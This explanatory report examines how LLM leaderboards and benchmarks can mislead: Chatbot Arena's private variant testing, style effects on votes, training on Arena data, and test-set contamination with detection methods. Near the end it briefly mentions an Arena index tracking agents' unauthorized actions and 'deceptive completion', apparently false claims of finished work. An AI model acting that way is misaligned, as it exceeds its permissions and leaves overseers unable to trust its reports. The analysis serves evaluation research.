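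In its first response on social media, the Arena said that its policy stopped companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". It published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the response did not address the point that interested him most. A company that must publish the score of the model it releases can still use the test scores to decide which model to release. The other models and their scores go unpublished. The Arena's rule is meant to stop a company from advertising one model with another's result, but it failed to do so with Llama 4.

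### How much of a winner's lead is real?

The following example helps separate the effects. It uses the same statistical model as both sides but is not taken from either. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, the number found for Meta, and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

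If the variants are identical, the standard deviation of their measured scores is the standard error, 6.3 points. The winner then scores about 13 points above the average variant, entirely by chance.

If the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, and the winner leads the average variant by about 42 points. Each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, and true differences account for 400 of the 440 units of variance. About 38 of the 42 points would therefore remain after any number of fresh votes, and only 4 are luck. Luck contributes less than it does with identical variants because true differences now mostly determine which variant wins.

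The 38 points are real on the Arena's scale, but this means only that voters prefer this variant. Suppose the true differences combine two independent factors, capability, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and style appeal, with a standard deviation of about 19.4. The combined standard deviation is again 20 points. Capability then accounts for 25 of the 400 units of variance, or one sixteenth, and so for about 2 of the 38 points.

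| What differs among the 27 variants | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Luck | Style appeal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability only (standard deviation 20) | 42 | 4 | 0 | 38 |
| Mostly style (19.4), some capability (5) | 42 | 4 | 36 | 2 |

The Arena's defence describes the middle row, while its critics fear the bottom row is closer to the truth. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which is right, because both rows would produce the same scores with the same confidence intervals. The disagreement is about what the Arena measures apart from noise.

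The example also assumes that style and capability are unrelated. The outcome is less favourable if changes that appeal to voters tend to make a model slightly worse at other things. In the bottom row, a correlation between style and capability below about −0.26 would make the winner less capable, on average, than a variant picked at random. Meta said it had trouble balancing conversation with reasoning in Maverick, which suggests that such trade-offs occur, but nobody has published an estimate of their size. A positive correlation is also possible and would help the Arena's case.

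The standard deviation of 20 is an assumption, though not an implausible one. After subtracting the noise, the gap between Cohere's two larger models implies a standard deviation of about 24, but one pair is too few for a reliable estimate. The drop from second place to 32nd between Meta's experimental and released Mavericks also shows that two versions under one name can differ by much more than luck would explain. If a company's variants were much more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 27 would lead by only about 16.

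The number of variants matters less than one might expect. The following figures use the same assumptions as the top two rows above.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain if true scores have a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 |

Testing ten variants instead of one brings more than two thirds of the gain from testing 50. A small developer with ten variants would not be far behind Meta with 27, but a developer that tests a single model gets no gain. The gap between companies that use private testing and those that don't is therefore a bigger problem than Meta's unusually high count.

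### What the rules have allowed since 2024

The Arena had been listing models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. In its 2025 reply, it also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release.

In mid-2025, LMArena revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to include the promised sentence that all providers may test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints. It also announced a public list of models retired from battles. LMArena added the warning label, now called "preliminary", to its policy on 8 September 2025, and the label appeared on the leaderboard ten days later, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

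Unlike the label the Arena had promised, this one applies to every model that was tested anonymously before its release, so a company can't avoid it by testing only ten variants. The label stays until there are "enough fresh votes", but the Arena no longer specifies how many votes that takes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, while the Arena's estimate of 11 points assumed 3,000. With 1,000 votes, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points by luck.

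Fresh votes remove this luck, but how quickly depends on whether the Arena keeps the old ones. If it adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 from the test period, the 13 points in the example shrink to about 8, and it takes 27,000 fresh votes to bring them down to about 1. If it drops the old votes, the luck from selection is gone at once. The policy does not specify which it does. The Arena did leave out older votes in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month. The changelog gives no reason.

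Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, keeps the label and adds a new way onto the leaderboard. Previously, a model had to be publicly available through downloadable weights, a programming interface or a consumer service. Now a company can have a score published before the general release if visitors can already chat with the model on the Arena. The company must announce the early access publicly, open the model to everyone within two weeks of the score's publication, and keep the model available to the Arena for at least 30 days.

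This route requires the written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical. If the Arena finds that they differ, it takes the model off the leaderboard until it has retested it. It does the same if the company misses the two-week deadline or withdraws access too early. At least on paper, the confirmation requirement would prevent a repeat of Llama 4, since Meta could not truthfully have given such a confirmation for its experimental Maverick. It is less clear how the Arena would detect a difference. It can run the released version of an open-weight model itself, but a company that serves its model only through its own computers could change it without outsiders seeing the change directly.

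The identical-model condition also doesn't prevent selection. A company can test 27 variants under anonymous labels, choose the highest-scoring one, and truthfully confirm that it will release exactly that model. The preliminary label reduces the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck, but neither rule reduces the part that comes from style appeal, which is 36 of the 42 points in the bottom row of the example.

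Under the 2026 policy, companies may still withdraw an anonymous variant before its test is complete. They can't stop the test of a public model once it starts, and the Arena publishes the score whatever it is. For an anonymous variant, the Arena shares the result privately with the company and removes the variant from the site. No rule requires anyone to publish the scores of the variants that lost or to say how many there were.

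Singh and colleagues had asked for both. Willison wanted a footnote on every first-place model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. He wrote that this would show him whether a company was mainly gaming the benchmark or had built a family of models that scored well in every version. The footnote would also supply the number of variants and the spread of their scores, which the calculation above had to assume. The April 2026 policy does not provide for such a footnote.

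## What do Arena voters reward, and can a model be tuned to it?

Picking the variant that voters like best produces a better model only if voters reward good answers. They do reward correct and useful ones, but length, layout and tone also affect their votes. The Arena's researchers have estimated these effects since August 2024 and use the estimates to adjust scores. Critics doubt that any adjustment can make votes reliable when voters don't check facts.

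### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the Arena, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. The researchers measured each answer's length in tokens and counted its headings, list items and bold passages. Answers with more of each tended to get more votes. Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, which came second.

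A follow-up in April 2025 added emoji and tone. LMArena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun ("Roast me").

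These win rates may exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers could also be longer or come from stronger models. Tone can also be correlated with correctness. In the sample answer that LMArena published to illustrate a negative tone, the model was asked how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. Its response was a complaint that the user didn't need to specify that Sally is a girl, followed by the answer seven. The correct answer is one, so someone who voted against this response may have done so because it was wrong.

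### How style control works

Style control adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For a battle between models A and B, the probability that A wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The two β are the models' strengths, on a scale where one unit equals about 174 Arena points. Each z compares the two answers on one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight voters give that feature. If every γ were zero, this would be the ordinary formula.

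The calculation starts with the z values. For length, it is

$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

followed by a rescaling that makes the features comparable. Dividing by the total turns the difference into a relative one. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the fraction is 0.02, but between 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33.

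A logistic regression then finds the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some battles and shorter in others. If models tend to win more when their answers are longer, length gets a positive weight. The leaderboard ranks the models by β alone, which predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

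LMSYS published the following weights. The conversion to Arena points assumes that each feature was rescaled in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation.

| Feature | Weight with all four features | In Arena points | Weight if length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

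Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against an opponent, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving 27, which correspond to a 54% win rate.

The last column shows that such weights depend on which other features are in the regression. When the researchers left length out, the weight of lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists and the regression attributed length's effect to lists. When LMArena added tone and emoji in 2025, length kept almost the same weight, 0.238, while a very positive tone got only 0.029 and emoji got just below zero. The emoji in the experimental Maverick's answers therefore probably won few votes by themselves, though they came with a cheerful tone that voters liked.

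The adjustment moved some models many places in August 2024. Models could still share a rank then, so three in this table start in sixth place.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
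| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment for style, both small models fell behind most of the leading ones, and both Claude models rose. Claude 3 Opus seems to have ranked low mainly because of its plain formatting, since controlling for length alone moved it up only two places. On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Style therefore explained much of why the small models had ranked so high and the Claude models so low. It did not explain the top model's lead, which held under every version of the adjustment.

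Other rankings have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also collects users' preferences and controls for style. But the weights given to style in one setting may not be right for another. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models used web search, and it went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

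### What the adjustment gets wrong

Style control can take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression has no measure of correctness, so it may count some of the benefit of being right as an effect of length.

The adjustment also misses a good deal, because any appeal that the regression doesn't measure ends up in β, where it looks like strength. The 2025 tone labels probably catch some open flattery, such as praise for a "delightful question", but they would miss a model that calmly agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Neither version of the adjustment measures how confident an answer sounds.

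Even an attentive voter can find it hard to judge whether a confident answer is true. In another of LMArena's samples, a user asks which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The model names James Dean, describes the dog riding in his Porsche, gives the year of the dog's death and lists three sources. A voter would have to look this up to know whether any of it is true, and if it is false, the details make it more convincing. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers and found the ratings too lenient towards factual errors.

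Developers can also use the published list of controlled features to see which ones are no longer worth optimizing. Once the Arena subtracts the effect of bold text, a company that wants votes has more reason to look for a kind of appeal that the Arena doesn't subtract. The experimental Maverick may have had such an appeal, since it still ranked fifth with style control on.

LMSYS said in 2024 it looked forward to running randomized trials of style, which could help separate the appeal of style from the appeal of content.

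### Who receives the prompts, and how often they recur

A developer that wants to tune a model to Arena voters needs to know what they ask. Every battle sends the voter's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can record every prompt that reaches it. If another company hosts the model, the developer must use the data the Arena publishes or request data from 20% of the battles its models took part in.

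Singh and colleagues used the number of Arena battles each developer's models appeared in between January 2024 and April 2025 to estimate how much data that developer could have collected.

| Recipient | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

The paper and LMArena have nearly the same figure for open models as a whole. LMArena objected that the paper put them at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only models with fully open-source licences. The paper counts open-weight models such as Llama separately, and the two groups add up to 38.6%. An imbalance between companies remains, since OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while the 124 open models shared less than two fifths.

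The imbalance arises partly because the site shows new and leading models more often, and LMArena points out that the biggest labs often have several of the best ones. On 28 February 2025, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled. A model from Reka, a startup, appeared in 5 of the 151 sampled on a day in March. These samples are small, but chance alone would not produce a gap that wide.

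The shares measure how much data companies could have collected. Nobody outside the companies knows which of them trained on it, though Singh and colleagues think several probably used it.

Old prompts are most useful if voters keep asking the same things. To measure how often they do, the researchers looked at 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere's models received through the Arena from November 2024 to April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

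Memorizing answers to these prompts would raise a model's score only a little. Suppose a developer has already seen the prompts used in 7.3% of a month's battles, and its model would otherwise win half the time. In the extreme case where the model won all of those battles, its overall win rate would rise to 53.7%, a gain of about 25 Arena points. If good preparation raised its win rate in those battles to 60%, the gain would be 5 points.

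Knowing the kinds of questions people ask is probably more useful than knowing the exact prompts. Arena users lean towards software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite an observation that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A company with a current supply of prompts could notice such a shift early and add more Russian to its training data, while one relying on old public data might miss it.

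### Training a model on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model, with 7 billion parameters, for the same number of steps. They varied only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the Arena's researchers had selected from real conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better of the two. They also tested all three copies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

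| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. That is far too large to be luck, since chance typically moves a win rate by about two percentage points with 500 prompts. Most of the improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data.

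LMArena replied that the experiment was not about the Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. This is a good objection to the number, since a 112% gain as judged by GPT-4o does not translate into any particular number of Arena points. Model judges' preferences can also differ from people's. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that they did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. The extra training may therefore have taught Cohere's model to write answers that suit GPT-4o's preferences more than people's.

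Singh and colleagues defend the experiment by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those from human votes. This correlation is a reason to take ArenaHard seriously as a stand-in for the Arena, and the Arena's own researchers can't easily dismiss it because they published it. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of data as the test. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it weakens the defence more than LMArena's complaint about the missing human labels does.

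The MMLU scores are limited evidence for the paper's conclusion that the gains "do not translate to broader generalization". MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at open-ended requests without answering more of those questions correctly. Open-ended requests from outside the Arena would have been a better test. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on real conversations from another website, so it doesn't show whether the gains depended on Arena data or whether any real conversations would have helped.

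Training on Arena conversations made a model much better at Arena-style prompts, at least according to a model judge, but did not make it more knowledgeable. The evidence from human voters comes from the experimental Maverick, which Meta tuned for conversation and which reached second place. Together, these results make it likely that a company with plenty of Arena data can climb the ranking by using it, though neither gives a reliable estimate of how far.

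### Surge's audit of 500 votes

Surge AI thinks the problem lies with the voters. It examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, a user asked about cake pans. The winning answer claimed that a round nine-inch pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, and the losing answer correctly explained that they differ. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, and the round one about 64. In the other example, the winning answer misplaced a line from The Wizard of Oz.

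Surge sells data, so it has a commercial interest in persuading AI companies that free votes are worthless. Its 52% finding could still be right, but its article doesn't explain how Surge chose the votes, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which answer had won.

What the figure means also depends on which votes Surge counted. If it counted only votes for one model or the other, random votes would have disagreed with Surge about half the time, and the voters did no better. If it also counted ties and votes that both answers were bad, two careful people could easily disagree that often about matters of taste. Random votes would give all models roughly the same score, but the Arena's scores differ by far more than chance would produce, so voters must be responding to something. Surge says they respond to length, formatting and confidence.

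Careless voting alone would do limited harm, because it would narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. If three in ten voters picked at random, a model that would win 70% of battles among careful voters would win 64%, and its lead would shrink from 150 points to 100. The order changes only if voters make mistakes that favour some models over others, for instance by believing whichever answer sounds more confident. Surge's two examples show mistakes of this kind, but they are too few to establish how common such mistakes are.

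Surge and LMArena agree about length. But Surge also lists emoji among the easiest ways to gain votes, while LMArena estimates that they make almost no difference after controlling for length, formatting and tone.

### The case for votes

When someone asks a chatbot for a letter or advice, there is often no answer key, so asking that person is a sensible way to judge the response. Although Singh and colleagues criticize the Arena, they write that people are the best judges of qualities such as coherence and readability, and that human votes avoid some of the biases of model judges.

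The prompts are also mostly new, with only 7.3% returning word for word the next month, so a developer can't reach the top by memorizing answers as it might on a fixed exam. A model that improves because its developer studied what people ask may be better for those people, even if its MMLU score stays the same.

Voters can have good reasons to prefer a style. Headings make a long answer easier to use, and some people want a chatbot to be friendly. Someone choosing a model to talk to may reasonably prefer the ordinary score, while the style-controlled score is more useful for judging which model reasons better. Comparing the two is more informative than using either alone, because a large difference suggests that much of a model's rank comes from presentation.

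Votes are a poor guide to accuracy when the voter can't check the answer. A person who asks about a drug interaction or a tax rule usually doesn't know the answer, and votes before seeing any consequences of relying on it.

### Corrections since 2025

Arena has changed how it processes votes several times since Singh and colleagues published their criticism. In July 2025, it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits how often the most common ones count. The filter removes about 10% of votes and makes it less useful to prepare a model for popular questions. Arena also strengthened its filter for conversations in which users try to identify the model.

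On 17 September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. This partly answers Surge's complaint that the site has no quality control. The filter should catch people who click at random, but if many voters read both answers and believe the more confident one, it won't catch them, because their voting won't be anomalous. Singh and colleagues also cite several studies showing that people can deliberately manipulate a public vote.

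Arena Expert followed in November 2025. It ranks models only on prompts that require deep and specific reasoning, which make up 5.5% of the total, compared with about a third for the older category of hard prompts. Arena says the expert prompts separate models more sharply. People who ask such questions may also be better able to judge the answers, though some will be asking because they don't know the answer.

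In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles. A user who has been talking to one model gets answers from two randomly drawn models and can vote between them. These votes come with longer and harder prompts, but Arena found two new biases in them: voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it corrected for both biases as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry regression, a method that works for biases someone has noticed and can measure.

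Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on longer tasks done with tools, using signals from people's behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting file, express disapproval or have to try again. A download can be better evidence than a vote, since someone who intends to use a file has a reason to care whether it is right.

These signals have also had faults. The steerability score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it could judge. In October it made a similar change to its score for command-line errors, which had ignored sessions without errors. A language model now decides which commands really failed,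 so part of this ranking again depends on a model judge.

On 8 October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index built from the same kind of sessions. It tracks failures including unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". If "deceptive completion" covers agents' false claims to have finished work, the index measures a form of confident error that style control cannot remove from votes.

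## How do test questions get into training data, and what does it do to scores?

A static benchmark's fixed questions can end up in a developer's training data. A model trained on them can then answer correctly from memory instead of working out the answer.

### Routes into the training data

People quickly copy a new benchmark's questions into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026). A developer that collects web text in bulk can therefore pick up copies even if it excludes the benchmark's own page.

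For some benchmarks, the answers were public before the questions existed. The tasks in SWE-bench come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects, so a developer that trains a model on those projects' code also trains it on the answers. Keeping the test private doesn't solve this problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports, where a model can learn the answers from the reports even if no question leaks.

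Test questions also appear in training data reworded or translated. One problem from the programming site Codeforces involves helping someone called Tina shrink a grid of zeros and ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained a reworded version that still used the name Tina.

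Some reworded test questions come from other models, because developers increasingly train on LLM-written text. If an LLM has memorized test questions, it can reproduce them in that text. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, in a set of exercises generated by GPT-3.5. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 had memorized the test, since simple programming exercises often resemble each other.

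Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers can expose the test, because the researcher has to send the developer the questions. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between November 2022 and October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used ChatGPT's website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what people typed. Together they sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, in some cases with the correct answers. The total is an estimate, because many papers didn't state how many questions they used, and the review doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on the questions.

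### Accident, neglect and intent

The Olmo 3 case was almost certainly an accident, since a team that wanted to cheat would hardly publish the evidence. Its developers published the training data, which is unusual, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that it contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers had filtered the data to remove test questions and had reported a score on ZebraLogic. They have since fixed the error.

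Neglect is harder to judge. A developer that runs no filter at all is plainly negligent, but many developers run one that looks only for exact or nearly exact copies. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that reworded test questions get past such filters. A company has little reason to pay for a better filter if the result is a lower score, and at some point its failure to look for reworded questions becomes deliberate.

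Test questions can get into training data through accident, neglect or intent, and the same text can raise the score by the same amount in each case. The cases differ in what people at the company knew, but the evidence for that would be in internal messages or records of how the team chose its data, which outsiders can't see. For closed models, outsiders often can't even establish that the text was there, so Angulo and colleagues recommend "unknown" as an honest entry in a contamination report. They also examined 41 documents, about half of them releases from seven organizations and the rest evaluation papers. None covered all five kinds of contamination in their classification.

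Releasing training data can make a model look more contaminated than its competitors, because outsiders can search the data for test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because nobody can search the data of most other models.

### How far a leak can raise a score

If a share *c* of a test's questions leaked, the direct effect on the score is

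$$\text{gain} = c \times (\text{accuracy on leaked questions} - \text{accuracy without the leak})$$

OpenAI reported in 2023 that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 67%. If it got every leaked task right, it must have solved 56% of the others. The leak therefore added at most 11 points, assuming the leaked tasks were no harder than the rest. A stronger model can gain less this way because it would have solved more of the leaked tasks anyway.

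Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case by training small models on reworded versions of entire test sets.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

CodeLlama outscored GPT-4 on HumanEval after training on reworded versions of the test's tasks rather than the originals. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU similarly raised Llama's score on the English version to 80.9%. These figures show what is possible rather than typical, because no developer would train on a whole test this intensively by accident.

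Spiesberger and colleagues tested a smaller amount of contamination by replacing 500 of 10,000 training examples with questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They used four reworded versions of each of 125 questions, which make up half the test. They then compared the model trained on this mix with the same model trained on the original 10,000 examples.

| Model | Gain on the reworded half | Gain on the other half |
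|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The models also improved on questions that hadn't leaked, and the formula above doesn't count that improvement. Part of Olmo's gain is misleading, however, because the uncontaminated copy's score on the other half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training.

This dose is also probably less realistic than the researchers claim. They estimated it from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and found no natural copies of MuSR questions in Olmo's data. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code is likely to contain one. Harder or more unusual questions probably leak less often.

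### Searching the training data

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search for text that appears in both the test and the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted 13 matching words in a row as contamination, and for GPT-4 it counted 50 matching characters. Such checks are fast, but they require access to the training data and can produce false positives, such as when two different exam questions have the same four answer options.

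They also miss reworded questions. Yang and colleagues give the example of a GSM-8K question about Janet, who sells her ducks' eggs for $2 each.

| Original | Reworded version |
|---|---|
| "lay 16 eggs per day" | "produce 16 eggs each day" |
| "eats three for breakfast" | "consumes three of them for her morning meal" |
| "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" | "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily" |
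| "sells the remainder at the farmers' market" | "remaining eggs are sold at the daily farmers' market" |

In both versions, Janet has nine eggs left to sell and earns $18. But the two full texts never share more than four words in a row (such as "muffins for her friends"), or about 25 characters. Neither of OpenAI's rules would catch the copy. A rule that flagged four-word matches would, but it would also flag any page containing "at the farmers' market".

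Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the reworded test questions they had found in Olmo's training data. The best filter removed 6.5% of the reworded Codeforces questions, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together, they removed 0.6% of the reworded MBPP questions. The Olmo team had already filtered the data once, which may have removed the copies that were easiest to catch and made these filters look less effective than they are.

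Searching by meaning finds more matches. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. An LLM then checks whether the closest pairs are really the same question. Spiesberger and colleagues used this method on up to 500 candidates per problem and found at least one match for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every MBPP problem. In a check against human labels, the LLM wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match. At that rate, 500 candidates would produce about 27 false matches, so the result depends heavily on a second, stronger model that rechecked the accepted pairs.

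Benchmark creators can also make their files easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then remove every page containing the string from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly trained on such a page. But the string doesn't help if someone copies a question without it, and it works as a filter only if developers look for it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends adhering strictly to canary strings and password-protecting published tests.

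### Testing the model from outside

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for traces of test questions in the model itself. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, and passages from its training data tend to get higher probabilities than similar new ones. Likelihood tests look for this difference. But easy or familiar sentences also get high probabilities, so the tester needs equally predictable new questions for comparison, and these are hard to find. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on LLMs, later training on human feedback can also erase the difference.

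Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for comparison questions by using the order of the test. In many benchmarks, the order of the questions has no meaning. A clean model should therefore give the published order about the same probability as any other, while a contaminated one may have memorized which question follows which. The researchers split the test into 50 groups of questions and calculate for each group

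$$s = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

If the average *s* is further above zero than chance would explain, they conclude that the model trained on the test. They can choose the false alarm rate in advance, which is the method's main advantage over ordinary likelihood tests.

To measure the order test's sensitivity, researchers trained a small model on data that contained ten test sets, some of them once and others 10 to 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once. It detected all those that appeared ten times or more, with a false-alarm probability below one in ten billion. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

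They then examined publicly available models on eight benchmarks and found little contamination. The strongest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on one science test. With nearly 40 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that low about 4% of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the order test to several 7-billion-parameter models on multilingual benchmarks, and the test flagged all of them except the base version of Google's Gemma.

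The order test requires the probabilities a model assigns to a text, which many commercial services don't provide. It detects only word-for-word copies in the published order, and it can give a false positive if that order is meaningful, for example if questions about the same passage are grouped together.

Testers need only a model's written output to check whether it can complete a truncated question. If the model reproduces the missing words exactly, it has probably trained on the question, though a short or formulaic ending may be easy to guess. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it. Balloccu and colleagues note that some services block output that closely matches training text, and that training on a question can help a model without making it memorize the wording. A model that trained on the reworded Janet question wouldn't complete the original. *EvalSafetyGap*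 (2026), which compares detection methods, concludes that none covers every type of contamination.

### Qwen2.5 and the missing ends of questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a completion test to Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models that Alibaba released in September 2024. The researchers showed models the first 60% of each mathematics question and counted how often they wrote the rest exactly. The main question set was MATH-500, 500 problems that had long been public. For comparison, the researchers also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and used questions published after Qwen2.5's release.

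| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If Qwen were simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it would not have fallen to zero on the newer tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench. Llama correctly answered 2.4% of the truncated MATH-500 questions.

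This is strong evidence of contamination but not of cheating. AMC and AIME are school competitions, and many websites publish their problems with worked solutions. Alibaba could have collected them without downloading a benchmark. The results also don't show how much of Qwen's score depends on memory, because a model may be able to solve a memorized problem without relying on memory. Retests on new questions, such as GSM1k, measure that dependence more directly.

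Wu and colleagues used the finding to explain why several research groups had improved Qwen's MATH-500 score with reinforcement learning even when they rewarded its answers at random. The same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training merely made Qwen better at retrieving memorized answers, so they repeated the experiment with randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

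The researchers conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains. That is plausible, but the arithmetic problems are not just new. Unlike MATH-500, they test long calculations, and exact answers were so rare that the researchers had to give partial credit for nearly correct ones. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from Qwen learning the expected answer format. The completion results are better evidence of contamination than this experiment.

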